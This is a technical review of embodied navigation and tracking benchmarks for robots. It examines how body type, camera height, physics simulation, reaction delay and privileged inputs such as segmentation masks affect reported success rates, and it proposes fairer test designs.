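Wang and colleagues attribute much of the variation between robots to camera height. They tested this on the humanoid, using a version of CMA trained without the additional samples. With the default camera height of 1.2 m, it succeeded in 10.3% of episodes. A version with the height set to 1.8 m, to match the humanoid, succeeded in 13.6%. The 3.3-point gain is slightly more than chance in the episodes would usually produce.

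So camera height matters, but this experiment doesn't show that it explains why the four-legged robot almost always failed. Wang and colleagues could have tested that by training a version with a camera at 0.5 m and running it on the four-legged robot. A rise in success from about 5% to 15% would have been strong evidence that camera height was the cause, while a rise to only 7% would have suggested that the cause was something else about the robot.

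The way the humanoid moves also affects the success rate. The Habitat-trained policy succeeded in 21.7% of episodes, rather than 16.0%, when the simulator placed the humanoid directly at each new position without physics. This difference is larger than the one from adjusting the camera, although the two experiments used different versions of CMA.

#### What joint training adds

The last row of the table seems to strongly support training on several robots at once. On the humanoid, success rises from 16.0% with Habitat data alone to 26.9% when the training data also cover all three robots. Wang and colleagues call the resulting model "One-for-All".

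Most of that improvement comes from the humanoid's own data. A version that started with the same Habitat training and then trained only on the humanoid reached 23.3%, which accounts for 7.3 of the 10.9 points. Adding the other two robots contributed the other 3.6 points, only just more than the margin of error. Adding them also increased the amount of training data, and more data from the humanoid might have helped just as much.

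Without Habitat data, joint training barely changes the results for the humanoid or the four-legged robot compared with training on that robot alone. The wheeled robot gains nearly 4 points, which is some evidence that robots can benefit from each other's data.

Joint training is useful for a mixed fleet because one policy can control all three robots without doing worse on any of them. But it doesn't test unseen bodies, since all three robots contributed training data. Wang and colleagues could run that test with the data they already have by training on two robots and testing on the third, holding out each robot in turn.

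### Four humanoids on the same routes

HumanoidVLN has a cleaner design. Pham and colleagues ran four existing navigation models on four humanoids, using the same 933 episodes and identically worded instructions. None of the models had trained on the benchmark. They planned routes with enough clearance for the largest robot, so that no robot did worse because it couldn't fit through a gap.

The robots are the Unitree G1, the H1 and two company prototypes called Internal-A and Internal-B. The table gives success rates in per cent and, in brackets, the percentage of episodes that included a fall.

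| Model | G1 (1.32 m tall) | H1 (1.80 m) | Internal-A (1.61 m) | Internal-B (1.17 m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaVILA | 28.2 (7.9) | 22.0 (71.0) | 31.7 (2.7) | 26.8 (7.0) |
| StreamVLN | 26.8 (9.5) | 14.4 (64.5) | 31.8 (2.7) | 21.5 (7.9) |
| DualVLN | 35.1 (5.5) | 17.7 (27.1) | 32.7 (3.6) | 30.2 (7.1) |
| JanusVLN | 44.6 (7.4) | 29.4 (30.8) | 50.4 (2.8) | 49.8 (10.0) |

All four models do worst on the H1. JanusVLN does best on every robot, so testing on any one of them would be enough to pick the best of the four. Its success rate is harder to predict from a single robot, because it succeeds in 50% of episodes on Internal-A and 29% on the H1.

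Height doesn't explain the results well. The H1 is the tallest robot and has the lowest scores, but the second tallest, Internal-A, has the highest average success rate. The effect of changing bodies also seems to depend on the model. JanusVLN does almost equally well on Internal-A and Internal-B, although their cameras are 43 cm apart in height, while StreamVLN loses 10 points between the two.

#### Why the H1 falls

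The H1 falls in 27% to 71% of episodes, while the other robots fall in at most 10%. A fall ends the episode, so a model can fail even when it interprets the instruction correctly.

Pham and colleagues trained a separate locomotion controller for each robot. This is sensible engineering, but the benchmark therefore can't distinguish a robot that is hard to balance from one with a poor controller. Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between robots may come from the body, the controller and its settings together.

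The navigation model also affects how often a robot falls. The H1 falls more than twice as often with NaVILA as with JanusVLN, even though both use the same type of path tracker, a program that turns the model's chosen actions into speed and heading commands for the locomotion controller. Perhaps NaVILA's actions require more awkward movements or take the robot closer to furniture, but the benchmark's averages don't show which.

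Results from other benchmarks also suggest that the H1's fall rate depends on more than its body. In VLN-PE, it fell in 9% to 23% of episodes on the Room-to-Room routes in unfamiliar buildings, depending on the navigation method. With one method, it fell in 55% of episodes in a set of synthetic homes. OmniNavBench uses VLN-PE's locomotion controllers, yet falls account for 60% to 80% of the H1's failures there. The benchmarks define falls differently and use different tasks, so these figures aren't directly comparable.

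NaVILA's results on the H1 are also puzzling, because it fell in 71% of episodes and succeeded in 22%. If every episode with a fall was a failure, it succeeded in about 76% of the episodes in which it stayed upright, compared with 31% on the G1. The H1 may have stayed upright mainly on short, easy routes, but that may not explain such a large difference. The software may also have counted some falls near the goal as successes. Separate success rates for episodes with and without falls would show whether it did.

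Testing each robot with two locomotion controllers would also help show why it falls. If a second controller reduced the H1's fall rate from 71% to 10%, the original controller would be responsible for most of the falls. If the robot fell equally often with both controllers, its build or the navigation model's commands would be more likely causes.

### Three robots on different routes

Sun and colleagues conclude from OmniNavBench that navigation models are highly sensitive to the type of robot. They tested four models on a wheeled Carter robot, the four-legged Aliengo and the H1. The success rates, in per cent, are:

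| Model | Wheeled | Four-legged | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTU3D | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PoliFormer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Uni-NaVid | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| OmniNav | 2.0 | 8.7 | 0.0 |

The claim depends mostly on OmniNav's scores, since each of the other three models scores nearly the same on every robot. The percentages suggest about 100 episodes per robot, which would mean OmniNav succeeded twice on the wheeled robot, nine times on the four-legged robot and never on the humanoid. The gap between nine and two could plausibly be due to chance, but the gap between nine and zero is less likely to be.

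Oracle success, a looser score, gives better evidence of a difference between the robots. It counts an episode if the robot comes within 2 m of the final goal at any time, even if it doesn't stop there. All four models have their highest oracle success on the four-legged robot. For the four models combined, the rate is about 17% on the four-legged robot, 9% on the wheeled robot and 6% on the humanoid.

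The comparison still doesn't show that the body is responsible, because the robots had different episodes. Sun and colleagues recorded about a third of the benchmark's human-controlled demonstrations with each type of robot, and gave the four-legged robot most of the stair-climbing routes. Stairs probably made those episodes harder, but other differences, such as shorter routes or more recognisable destinations, could have made them easier. Comparing the robots on the same flat routes would remove this uncertainty.

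Rewording the instructions had almost as large an effect as changing the robot. When Sun and colleagues rewrote the instructions in the first person, OmniNav's success rate on the four-legged robot rose from 8.7% to 14.5%. The difference between the four-legged and wheeled robots was 6.8 points. When so few attempts succeed, small changes in the test can have a large effect on the results.

The ranking of the robots also depends on the task. On the person-following parts of the instructions, Uni-NaVid succeeds 45% of the time on the wheeled robot, 23% on the four-legged robot and 24% on the humanoid. PoliFormer and OmniNav also follow people best on the wheeled robot. These percentages come from only about 30 cases per robot, but they are a reason not to call any one body easier in general.

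OmniNavBench is therefore better at showing that current models do badly on all three robots than at measuring how much each body contributes. The low scores on every robot suggest that the long, combined instructions are a larger obstacle than the robot's body.

### Training on thousands of random bodies

Three or four robots are too few to estimate how a policy will perform on new bodies in general. Researchers can instead generate bodies automatically. RING, a 2024 navigation policy, was trained on about a million random bodies in AI2-THOR. A real robot that was new to RING could therefore still resemble many of the bodies the policy had controlled in training.

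Wang, Tan and colleagues took the idea further in X-Nav by including the dynamics of the body. They generated 4,096 bodies each for small four-legged robots, large four-legged robots and wheeled robots. The wheeled robots ranged from 0.3 to 0.8 m long and from 5 to 20 kg. For the four-legged robots, they also varied leg length, leg mass and how strongly the motors responded to commands.

The training had two stages:

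1. For each group, an expert policy learned by trial and error to reach a goal among obstacles. It received information that a real robot would lack, including its exact mass and the height of the ground around it.
2. A single general policy then learned to copy 4,096 successful runs from each expert, without that extra information.

The general policy receives the goal position, the robot's length and width, and 128 distances calculated from a depth camera. It also receives recent commands and readings from the robot's own body sensors, which let it infer properties it isn't given directly. For example, if a leg moves less than expected after a command, the robot may be heavier or its motors weaker. For legged robots, the policy outputs joint positions, so it has to control walking as well as navigation.

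Wang, Tan and colleagues tested it on six commercial robots that were absent from training, with 3,000 simulated trials for each robot. They compared it with behaviour cloning, a simpler imitation method that uses the same demonstrations but chooses each action from the latest observation alone. The success rates, in per cent, are:

| Robot | Type | X-Nav | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 | Four-legged | 69.1 | 63.6 |
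| Unitree A1 | Four-legged | 71.6 | 70.2 |
| ANYmal B | Four-legged | 59.6 | 45.1 |
| Clearpath Jackal | Wheeled | 90.4 | 57.5 |
| Clearpath Dingo | Wheeled | 83.5 | 31.2 |
| iRobot Create 3 | Wheeled | 93.1 | 46.7 |

X-Nav averages an impressive 78% on robots it had never controlled. Behaviour cloning averages 52% with the same training bodies, so the training method matters as well as the range of bodies, especially for the wheeled robots.

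The individual scores are precise, with margins of less than 2 points, because each robot had thousands of trials. The average for new robots is much less certain, with a 95% interval of roughly 64% to 92% when each robot is treated as one observation. Even this range assumes that the six robots are typical of those someone might use next. It also combines two different groups, since the wheeled robots average 89% on flat ground and the four-legged ones 67% on rough ground.

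#### Does a wider range of bodies help?

Wang, Tan and colleagues also trained versions with 128, 1,024 and 4,096 bodies per group. They kept the number of demonstrations at 4,096 per expert, so the versions with fewer bodies had more demonstrations from each body. They tested all three versions with the six commercial robots in four scanned Matterport3D homes. Success rose with the number of training bodies.

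This is good evidence that variety helps, because the versions with more bodies didn't have more demonstrations. Like UnrealZoo's experiment with one, two and eight training scenes, though, the result may depend on which examples happen to be in the training set. Repeating the experiment with several random sets of 128 bodies would show how much the choice of bodies matters.

"Unseen" has a fairly narrow meaning in these tests. Wang, Tan and colleagues chose the ranges to include real robots, so the six test robots are new combinations of familiar lengths, masses and motor strengths. Choosing the ranges this way is sensible for building a useful policy, but the tests don't show what happens with a robot outside them, such as a wheeled robot 1.2 m long. X-Nav also has no humanoids.

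Using distances instead of colour images also makes the task easier because a low camera and a high camera can give similar distances to the same wall, even though their images look different. This is probably one reason X-Nav transfers well to scanned homes after training among boxes, cylinders and pyramids. But a policy that receives only distances can't find a red chair or follow a particular person, so X-Nav's results don't show that a policy with richer visual input would cope equally well with new bodies.

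#### Giving each robot a code

A newer system, *X-NavDP* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), uses a learned code for each robot to handle differences between bodies. It builds on an existing navigation policy, which was trained further by trial and error on more than 500 simulated wheeled, four-legged and humanoid robots running at the same time in over 50 scenes. The shared policy plans a short path, and the code adjusts that path to suit the robot. Separate software converts the path into speeds, which each robot's own locomotion controller carries out.

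The additional training raised the overall success rate in simulation from 61.2% to 84.3%. The policy learned how different robots move, but it also learned to back out of dead ends and go around long obstacles, which might have helped a single robot too. The overall gain therefore doesn't measure how much the policy learned about different bodies.

The codes also make it awkward to add a new robot. X-Nav can take the length and width of any robot within its range as input and infer much of the rest, but X-NavDP has no code for a robot that wasn't included in its training. Someone would have to borrow a similar robot's code or train a new one, and only borrowing would count as a zero-shot test. X-NavDP may still be the better choice for a company that always uses the same few robots.

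Claims that a policy works with any body need similar care. S2E, another navigation model, is supposed to be embodiment-agnostic, meaning that it doesn't depend on a particular body, but its success rates on a humanoid are only 0.21 to 0.40. The term is more convincing as a description of how the software connects to robots than as a claim about performance.

### Designing a fair body test

A fair test needs a clear rule for which bodies count as unseen. Holding out all four-legged robots tests a larger change than holding out one robot dog while training on 13 similar ones. The two results should be reported separately, as in MimicAll, and the training data should exclude the held-out robots' camera positions.

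UnrealZoo would be a good place to start because it has many bodies. Researchers could train a tracker on humans and some of the animals, then test it on 12 other bodies, six from families used in training and six from new families. Running 20 episodes with each body in each of ten scenes would take 2,400 episodes, the same number as in Zhong and colleagues' experiment on training scenes. If results varied as much between bodies as they did in X-Nav, the margin of error for the average would be about 8 points.

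All bodies should use the same starting positions, targets and moving people, on routes that every body can complete. A second set of routes could include stairs, low gaps or walls that only some bodies can handle. Keeping the two sets separate would show whether a robot does better because the policy controls it well or because it can physically do more.

The test also needs a policy trained on each new body, with the same amount of data as the original policy. Let A be the original policy's success rate with its familiar body, B its success rate with the new body, and C the success rate of a policy trained on the new body. The total drop splits into two parts:

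A − B = (A − C) + (C − B)

The first part, A − C, estimates how much harder the task is with the new body. The second, C − B, estimates how much the score drops because the tracker never trained on that body, and only this part measures a failure to generalise. In Zhong and colleagues' test without distractors, A is 76% and B is 60%. If a tracker trained on the dog scored 70%, then 6 points of the 16-point drop would come from the dog being harder to use and 10 from its being unfamiliar.

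Training a policy for every new body would take a lot of compute, so researchers could do this for only three or four bodies. An untrained controller can serve as a rough check for the others, if researchers tune it equally carefully for each body.

To find the cause of a drop in performance, researchers should change one property at a time. In UnrealZoo, they could lower the human's camera to the dog's height, then restore it and change only the body's size. If lowering the camera caused 12 points of a 16-point drop, more training with low cameras would be the obvious next step. The separate effects might not add up to the full drop, because a low camera may matter more on a body that also turns slowly.

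UnrealZoo can't test balance or slipping, so those tests require a physics-based platform such as VLN-PE or HumanoidVLN. Testing each robot on that platform with at least two locomotion controllers would help to separate the effect of the robot from that of its controller. The controller also matters for training data, since Wang and colleagues found that success falls when the controllers used in training and testing don't match.

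Finally, the test should cover all four combinations of seen and unseen scenes and bodies. OmniAct, from research on robot manipulation, already holds out bodies and scenes together. Navigation and tracking researchers could do the same by testing each body in both the training scenes and the held-out scenes and publishing its results separately.

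## Movement, physics and reaction time

When a policy outputs "move forward 0.25 m", the simulator can place the body at the new position, play an animation, or calculate the forces on the body as a locomotion controller drives its legs or wheels. This choice determines which failures can occur. Timing also matters, because slow decisions do not hurt performance if the simulator pauses while the policy computes.

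### Three ways to take a step

Habitat's movement is kinematic, so the body has no legs to trip over and no momentum to carry it past its stopping point.

UnrealZoo plays animations from a system called Smart Locomotion. A horse's legs swing as it walks, but its hooves don't push it along, so it can't lose its footing. Crouching, jumping and climbing work the same way.

VLN-PE and OmniNavBench run on Isaac Sim, a physics simulator from Nvidia. For a legged robot in VLN-PE, the "forward" command sets a target speed. The locomotion controller moves the joints to reach that speed, and Isaac Sim calculates the forces and contacts. The robot rarely moves exactly as commanded. Sun and colleagues left low-level commands out of OmniNavBench's human demonstrations because inertia and friction require constant small corrections, which a navigation policy doesn't need to copy.

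| Movement | Platforms | Failures it rules out | Failures that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematic | Habitat | Falling, slipping, overshooting a stop | Wrong turns, collisions, stopping in the wrong place |
| Animated | UnrealZoo | Losing balance or grip, fumbling a door handle | The same, plus jumping or crouching at the wrong moment |
| Physical | VLN-PE, OmniNavBench | Only those outside the physics model, such as an overheating motor | Wrong turns and collisions, plus falling, slipping and getting stuck |

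VLN-PE also has a "flash" mode, which switches the physics off and places the robot directly at its target position, much as Habitat does. Researchers can therefore compare movement with and without physics, using the same robot in the same buildings.

### Training and testing with a physical controller

Wang and colleagues trained one version of the small CMA model on recordings of the H1 humanoid in flash mode and another on recordings of it walking under its controller. They then tested both versions with and without the controller. The results for unfamiliar buildings, in per cent, are:

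| Training | Test | Success | Came near the goal | Fell | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controller | No controller | 21.3 | 38.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Controller | No controller | 15.9 | 43.8 | 0 | 0 |
| No controller | Controller | 13.5 | 19.7 | 25.7 | 4.8 |
| Controller | Controller | 18.8 | 31.3 | 18.6 | 3.1 |

A robot counts as fallen if it leans more than 15 degrees sideways or 35 degrees forwards or backwards, or if its body sinks too close to its feet. It counts as stuck if it moves less than 0.2 m and turns less than 15 degrees over 50 steps.

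The version trained without a controller succeeds 7.8 percentage points less often in the physical test, but most of this drop is not evidence that walking makes the task harder. The drop can be split with the same formula used for a new body. When training and testing match, success is 2.5 points lower in the physical version of the task (18.8% against 21.3%), which is within the roughly 3 points that chance could produce. The other 5.3 points come from testing with a kind of movement that was absent from training.

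The mismatch also hurts performance in the other direction. The version trained with the controller scored 5.4 points lower than the other version when both were tested without one, even though nothing could fall in that test. So physically realistic training isn't better for every test. This second result is less certain, because the gap was only 1.7 points in familiar buildings.

The two mismatched versions failed in different ways. In the test without physics, the version trained with the controller came near the goal more often than any other but stopped there in only 36% of those cases, compared with 55% for the matched version. It apparently navigated well but misjudged when to stop. In the test with physics, the version trained without the controller came near the goal only half as often as it did without physics.

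Training with the controller reduced falls from 25.7% to 18.6% of episodes, but this explains only part of its benefit. If every robot that fell or got stuck failed, and no robot did both, the version trained without the controller succeeded in 19% of its remaining episodes and the version trained with it in 24%. Fewer falls and stuck robots alone would have raised success from 13.5% to only about 15%. The rest of the gain may have come from practice with a swaying camera and steps of uneven length.

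These results come from one robot and one small model, apparently with a single training run for each version. They also compare a controller with no controller, so they don't show what happens when a different walking controller replaces the one used in training. They are still a good reason to include a matched version whenever a model from Habitat is moved to a physical simulator. Without one, a low score could mean either that the robot is hard to steer or that the model has never steered it.

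### What an animated animal or vehicle can test

Running a policy on an UnrealZoo elephant or motorcycle mainly tests how it handles a new viewpoint and plans a route. The policy has to find gaps wide enough for the body and, if it can jump or crouch, decide when to do so. Zhong and colleagues present this as an advantage because researchers can study planning without building a controller for every movement. It can also make failures easier to diagnose. For example, slipping legs could not explain why their tracker, trained in a human body, did worse as a robot dog.

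The same test provides no evidence about balance, grip or braking. A real vehicle travelling at 10 m/s needs about 7 m to stop if its brakes slow it by 7 m/s every second, as they might on a dry road. On ice, where they might slow it by only 1 m/s every second, it needs 50 m. If the simulator sets the vehicle's speed to zero, it stops equally quickly on both surfaces.

Weather in UnrealZoo mostly changes what the agent sees. *Supplement Material for UnrealZoo* reports that the tracker trained in eight scenes succeeded in 86% of episodes on the snow map, as high a rate as in any of its 16 test scenes. This is some evidence that the agent can track people against snow, but it doesn't test whether the agent can walk on it.

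UnrealZoo's doors have only two states, open and closed. An agent that gets through one may have planned a sensible route, but a real robot would also have to reach the handle, turn it and keep clear of the door as it swings. The supplement lists limited physical accuracy first among UnrealZoo's weaknesses, and Zhong and colleagues plan to improve it.

### How simulated time works

Like AI2-THOR, Habitat normally waits for each action, so an agent that takes two seconds to choose an action gets the same score as one that makes the same choice in 20 milliseconds. This is convenient for research because results don't depend on the speed of the laboratory's computer.

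With slow computation, an agent makes fewer decisions per second and bases each one on an older image. The second problem can occur without the first. For example, a system that processes several images in parallel could send 30 commands per second, each based on an image taken a second earlier.

UnrealZoo's time-dilation wrapper controls how many decisions the policy makes per simulated second. The example in UnrealZoo's *Toolkits for Gym Envs* uses a reference rate of 30 frames per second. If a computer can make only 15 decisions per second, running the game at half speed gives the policy 30 per simulated second. Epic Games' *Cinematic Playback Rate in Unreal Engine* explains that the engine's time dilation affects all simulations in the world, so the target and the bystanders should slow down together.

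### The control-frequency experiment

Zhong and colleagues used this wrapper to test the tracker they had trained in the abstract room. They ran it in the same room at three fixed rates and once without frequency control. The last column below divides the average return by the average episode length:

| Frames per second | Success rate | Average return | Average length (steps) | Return per step |
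|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.34 | 184 | 377 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 303 | 449 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 368 | 482 | 0.76 |
| No frequency control | 0.74 | 275 | 425 | 0.65 |

Fixing the rate at 30 frames per second raised success by 18 points over the uncontrolled test, a bigger gain than the 12 points from training in eight scenes instead of one. Zhong and colleagues don't give the frame rate in the uncontrolled test.

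They conclude that trackers need fast control, but the success rates probably exaggerate the effect of control speed. An episode counts as a success if the tracker follows its target for 500 steps, whatever the frame rate. If each step is one decision, 500 steps last 167 simulated seconds at 3 frames per second but only 17 at 30, so the slower tracker has to follow its target for ten times as long.

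Dividing failures by simulated time changes the result considerably. The tracker failed about 0.3 times per simulated minute at 3 frames per second, 0.5 times at 10 and 0.3 times at 30. Frame rate may still matter, because it also changes how much simulated time the tracker has to recover. Under the usual 50-step rule, a tracker has 17 seconds to find a lost target at 3 frames per second but less than 2 seconds at 30.

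Return per step is better evidence because it measures how well the tracker keeps its distance and angle, rather than how long it lasts. It rises steadily from 0.49 to 0.76. It may still slightly favour the fast tracker, because a larger share of a short episode falls near the start, when the target is probably still well placed.

The experiment also has the same problem as VLN-PE's controller comparison. At 3 frames per second, the target jumps much further between images than it did in the recordings the tracker learned from. A tracker trained at 3 frames per second might do considerably better. A cleaner experiment would train one tracker for each frame rate, run every episode for 60 simulated seconds and allow the same number of seconds to recover a lost target.

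### How far a target moves during a delay

UnrealZoo's tracker should stay 2.5 m behind its target. If it stood still during a one-second delay, a person walking straight ahead at 1.4 m/s would be 3.9 m away by the end. The tracker's top speed is 1 m/s, so it couldn't close the gap until the person slowed down.

A person crossing in front of the camera causes a bigger problem. After *t* seconds, the target's angle from straight ahead is arctan(1.4*t* / 2.5):

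| Delay | Distance walked | Angle from straight ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 s | 0.05 m | 1° |
| 0.1 s | 0.14 m | 3° |
| 0.33 s | 0.47 m | 11° |
| 1 s | 1.4 m | 29° |
| 2 s | 2.8 m | 48° |

With a 90-degree camera, the target is still visible after 1 second but out of view after 2. Even after 1 second, the tracker needs almost another second to face where the target was at that moment, because it turns at no more than 30 degrees per second. A policy could reduce the problem by predicting where the target will be, which works well in an open square but badly near a corner.

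### Small policies against large models

Delay complicates comparisons between small trained policies and large vision-language models. Zhong and colleagues mention that GPT-4o had significant latency in UnrealZoo's tracking test, but they don't give its response time. GPT-4o scored 48 points lower than the small policy in scenes without distractors, and this gap could therefore reflect worse judgement, slower decisions or both.

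GPT-4o had another handicap in the navigation task. The prompt has it choose three actions at a time and states that each lasts one second. If the agent carries out all three before looking again, it can walk 3 m without reacting to a new image. On a map of narrow paths between boxes, that could matter as much as how well the model reasons.

Running every model twice separates the effect of poor decisions from the effect of slow ones. In the first run, the simulator waits while the model chooses each action, so the score measures how good its decisions are without time pressure. In the second, the simulator keeps running while the model computes, and the difference between the scores measures how much its slowness affects performance.

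#### Searching for objects against the clock

Lee, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *RTNav*, did this for programs that search for objects in Habitat. They built a layer that advances the simulator 30 times per second whether or not the agent has chosen an action. A 0.25 m move takes one second, so an agent that needed no time to compute could take the standard 500 actions within the 500-second limit. They first checked on a small set of episodes that their waiting mode reproduced each program's usual actions. Success rates over 2,000 episodes, in per cent, are:

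| Method | Simulator waits | Clock keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| BeliefMapNav | 65.5 | 27.3 |
| TriHelper | 52.7 | 43.7 |
| VLFM | 52.6 | 51.3 |
| GAMap | 48.8 | 44.3 |
| L3MVN | 47.9 | 47.7 |
| OpenFMNav | 46.3 | 32.9 |
| RTNav | Not reported | 61.8 |

BeliefMapNav, which keeps a detailed 3D map of where the object might be, falls from first place to last. L3MVN, which uses a much smaller language model to choose where to explore, barely changes. Anyone choosing from a leaderboard based on the waiting simulator would therefore pick the worst of these programs for a robot with this computer and time limit.

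The objects in these tests don't move, so a delay mostly uses up time. If an agent spent two seconds computing before every one-second move, it would manage only 167 actions instead of 500. The same delay would slow a faster robot relatively more, making each action nine times as long, rather than three, if a move took a quarter of a second.

RTNav, Lee and colleagues' own program, runs detection, mapping and steering in parallel and calls a vision-language model only when it needs to choose a new area or check a possible target. Its success rate of 61.8% is the highest when the simulator keeps running while the agent computes, and slightly below the 65.5% that BeliefMapNav reaches when the simulator waits.

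A larger model can be the better choice even when reaction time counts. On another version of the benchmark, RTNav succeeded in 72.3% of episodes with a 9-billion-parameter model but only 37.8% with a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family. RTNav rarely has to wait for the model, so the quality of the model's decisions matters more than its speed.

#### Following instructions among pedestrians

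Delay is more dangerous when people are moving. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners*, tested instruction-following models among simulated pedestrians, first with the simulator pausing and then with it running continuously. The table gives success and collisions with people, in per cent:

| Model | Success, paused | Success, running | Collisions, paused | Collisions, running |
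|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | 26.0 | 22.1 | 13.8 | 29.4 |
| NaVid | 36.4 | 25.4 | 11.8 | 32.1 |
| Uni-NaVid | 36.0 | 30.2 | 21.6 | 34.6 |
| NaVILA | 37.2 | 29.0 | 25.4 | 39.3 |
| DualVLN | 26.2 | 22.9 | 42.0 | 46.6 |
| SPARK-VLN | 41.6 | 34.8 | 24.8 | 29.3 |

NaVid has about 7 billion parameters and CMA about 36 million. NaVid leads CMA by 10.4 points when the simulator pauses while the agents compute, but by only 3.3 when it keeps running. The large models still benefit from understanding instructions better, since all of them stay ahead of CMA even then.

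Collisions increase more sharply than success falls, and NaVid's nearly triple. A success rate alone would hide most of the danger to pedestrians.

Some of the change may have little to do with how long the models take to compute. Hu and colleagues also tested a simple program that follows a precomputed path to a set of coordinates, which should need hardly any computing time. Its success fell from 60.0% to 56.7% when the simulator ran continuously, and its collisions rose from 33.9% to 37.6%. CMA's success fell by a similar amount, 3.9 points, so the continuous mode may be slightly harder for every agent, though that can't explain why CMA's collisions doubled.

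SPARK-VLN, the paper's own system, pairs a large model with a small, fast planner. Normally the planner has to wait for the large model to finish its answer. SPARK-VLN instead passes the model's internal signals to the planner while the model is still producing the answer, which cuts the time for each update from 0.79 to 0.19 seconds. A walking person covers about 0.26 m during the shorter update, compared with 1.1 m during the longer one.

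With the simulator running, this change raised success from 24.8% to 34.8%. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to fresher guidance, but collisions with people barely changed, from 29.7% to 29.3%. If faster reactions were the main benefit, collisions should have fallen too. The planner may have gained more from getting richer information from the large model than from getting it sooner. Testing both versions with the simulator paused would help settle this.

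### Making delay part of the test

A test that uses real time is realistic, but its results depend on the hardware. Lee and colleagues ran RTNav on three processors and found almost identical success rates, but RTNav took longer to finish on the processor designed for use inside a robot. For programs that call a model over the internet, the results also depend on the connection and on how busy the provider is.

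Adding a fixed delay inside the simulator avoids this. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) does so for robot arms, measuring the delay in control steps. The target keeps moving at 0.06 m/s during the delay, even if the arm is holding still to wait for its next command. Any laboratory can repeat such a test, whatever computer it uses. A walking person moves more than 20 times as fast as that target, so the same delay would be far more harmful when tracking a person.

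Researchers can also include delay in training. *TIC-VLA* (2026) trains a navigation model with delayed reasoning and measures its success in simulation as the delay increases. Further training by trial and error raised the model's success at every delay tested, just as practice under the test conditions helped VLN-PE's walking robot.

Researchers could easily test each of UnrealZoo's trackers with reaction delays of 0, 0.2 and 1 second, keeping the decision rate and the episode's length in simulated seconds the same. A robotics team could then measure the delay on its own robot and look up the score for the closest delay tested.

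## What the agent is given to see

Realistic lighting and textures matter only if they change the policy's input. A target is hard to find in colour images when it is in a dim car park or against a wall of the same colour, but a policy that receives the target's exact outline has neither problem.

### Where UnrealZoo's masks come from

The agents that Zhong and colleagues trained in UnrealZoo work from segmentation masks, images in which each object is a patch of flat colour. The navigation agent receives a mask and the target's position relative to its own. The tracker's network first condenses the mask into numbers using a mask encoder. GPT-4o receives colour images instead. In the tracking task, its prompt defines the first person in view as the target, and GPT-4o must keep identifying that person in later images. This harder input could partly explain why GPT-4o tracks worse than the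 trained agent.

A mask can come from the game engine, which tracks the object each pixel belongs to and can draw perfect outlines. It can also come from a segmentation model, a separate neural network that estimates the outlines from a colour image and sometimes gets them wrong. Neither the UnrealZoo paper nor *Supplement Material for UnrealZoo* specifies the source of the masks used in the tests.

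The other evidence is mixed. The tutorial in UnrealZoo's *Gym Interface* creates a tracking task with the engine's masks as the observation. Zhong and colleagues' code repository offers masks, colour images and depth images, and lists more detailed reinforcement-learning examples as still to do, so it is inconclusive. However, the tracker reuses a design that Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Empowering Embodied Visual Tracking with Visual Foundation Models and Offline RL*, where a segmentation model supplied the test masks. UnrealZoo's tracker also ran on a physical robot, which has no engine to draw masks.

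If the masks came from the engine, the tests didn't cover visual recognition. The tracker's 86% success rate on the snow map would be no evidence that it can pick out a person against snow. The crowd tests would also be easier than they look. If the target always had its own colour in the mask, a passer-by could block the tracker's view or path, but the tracker could hardly mistake that person for the target.

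If the masks came from a segmentation model, the rendering affected the results only through that model's mistakes. The success rate would then measure the tracking policy and the segmentation model together, and a better segmentation model could raise it without any change to the policy.

Running the tracker on the same episodes with engine masks and with estimated ones would separate failures caused by imperfect masks from its other failures. If its success rate fell from 80% with engine masks to 65% with estimated ones, imperfect masks would account for 15 percentage points of its failure rate.

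### How much a good mask helps

The earlier tracker's masks contain more help than the word "mask" suggests. A user types the categories to look for, such as "person" and "obstacles", and a segmentation model called DEVA outlines them and leaves the background black. In the first image of each episode, software chooses the target by scoring every outline that covers more than 15% of the image:

score = share of the image covered × (1 − distance from the centre)

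The distance runs from 0 at the centre of the image to 1 at the edge. An outline at the centre that fills 20% of the image scores 0.20, while one halfway to the edge that fills 30% scores 0.15. The software then paints the highest-scoring outline white and keeps it white for the rest of the episode.

Zhong and colleagues trained versions of that tracker on the same recordings with different inputs, then tested them in a room with varied obstacles and lighting:

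| Input | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Masks from SAM-Track, another segmentation model, with the target in white | 97% |
| Masks from DEVA, with the target in white | 92% |
| Masks from DEVA, with the target unmarked | 57% |
| Raw masks from the engine | 23% |
| Colour images | 3% |
| A box around the target | 0% |

The engine's raw masks have perfect outlines, but they did far worse than the estimated ones. The raw masks colour everything in view and don't single out the target. Marking the target and removing the background seem to have helped much more than precise edges.

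The 3% for colour images doesn't show that they are a bad input in general. The training set had only 42,000 steps, which is very little for learning to recognise people from pixels. SARL, which learned from colour images by trial and error for 24 hours, averaged 57% across five other test scenes.

White masks also make new targets look familiar to the policy. When the earlier tracker followed a horse, dog, sheep or pig, the user gave DEVA the animal's name, and the policy received a white shape much as it would for a person. The tracker succeeded in 90% to 100% of episodes with the white marking and 30% to 57% without it. This is a good result for the whole system but weaker evidence about the policy, which did not have to recognise the animals itself.

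The tracker in *Instance level Visual Active Tracking with Occlusion Aware Planning* (2026) uses a reference image to tell its target apart from similar figures. A reference image suits a robot that follows its owner, but it makes the test different from EVT-Bench's, where the agent may have only a written description.

### Information a real robot would have to estimate

A privileged input is information that a simulator can supply exactly but a real robot would have to estimate, such as masks or position. A robot without an external positioning system has to track its position by adding up its own movements, so small errors accumulate. An error of 2% over a 10 m route is 0.2 m, which is the success radius in Habitat's point-goal task.

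Simulated depth can also be unrealistically accurate. When a real camera measures depth by comparing two images, the error grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a camera that is off by 2 cm at 2 m could be off by 32 cm at 8 m. Glass and mirrors can also produce gaps or false readings. A policy trained only on perfect depth may treat a gap in the data as an open doorway.

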